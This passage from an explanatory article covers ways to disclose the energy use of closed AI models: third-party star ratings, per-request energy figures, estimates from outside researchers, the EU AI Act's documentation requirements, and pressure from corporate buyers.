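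Providers could submit their models for testing without releasing the weights. The AI Energy Score project offers a secure process for this and rates models from one to five stars. According to Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?*, no closed provider had yet submitted a model it used in production. Testing these models would allow fair comparisons between them, but the results would not reflect the batch sizes and idle time of the real service.

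A provider could also return an energy figure with each answer, as it already does with token counts. It would need a rule for dividing a shared server's energy among requests, and customers would need to know that rule and the equipment it covers. In March 2026, Johnson recommended that providers report such figures and noted that the data were still largely unavailable. When Sustainable AI Group released CLEER six months later, it said outsiders still could not directly measure closed models, and promised to replace its estimates if providers published trustworthy ones.

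Legal requirements don't yet supply the missing data. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to include known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation they keep for regulators, but not to publish it or to give the energy of a single request. Large customers may have more influence in the meantime. Hugging Face suggests that companies use energy ratings as a criterion when buying AI services, which would give providers a commercial reason to submit their models for testing.
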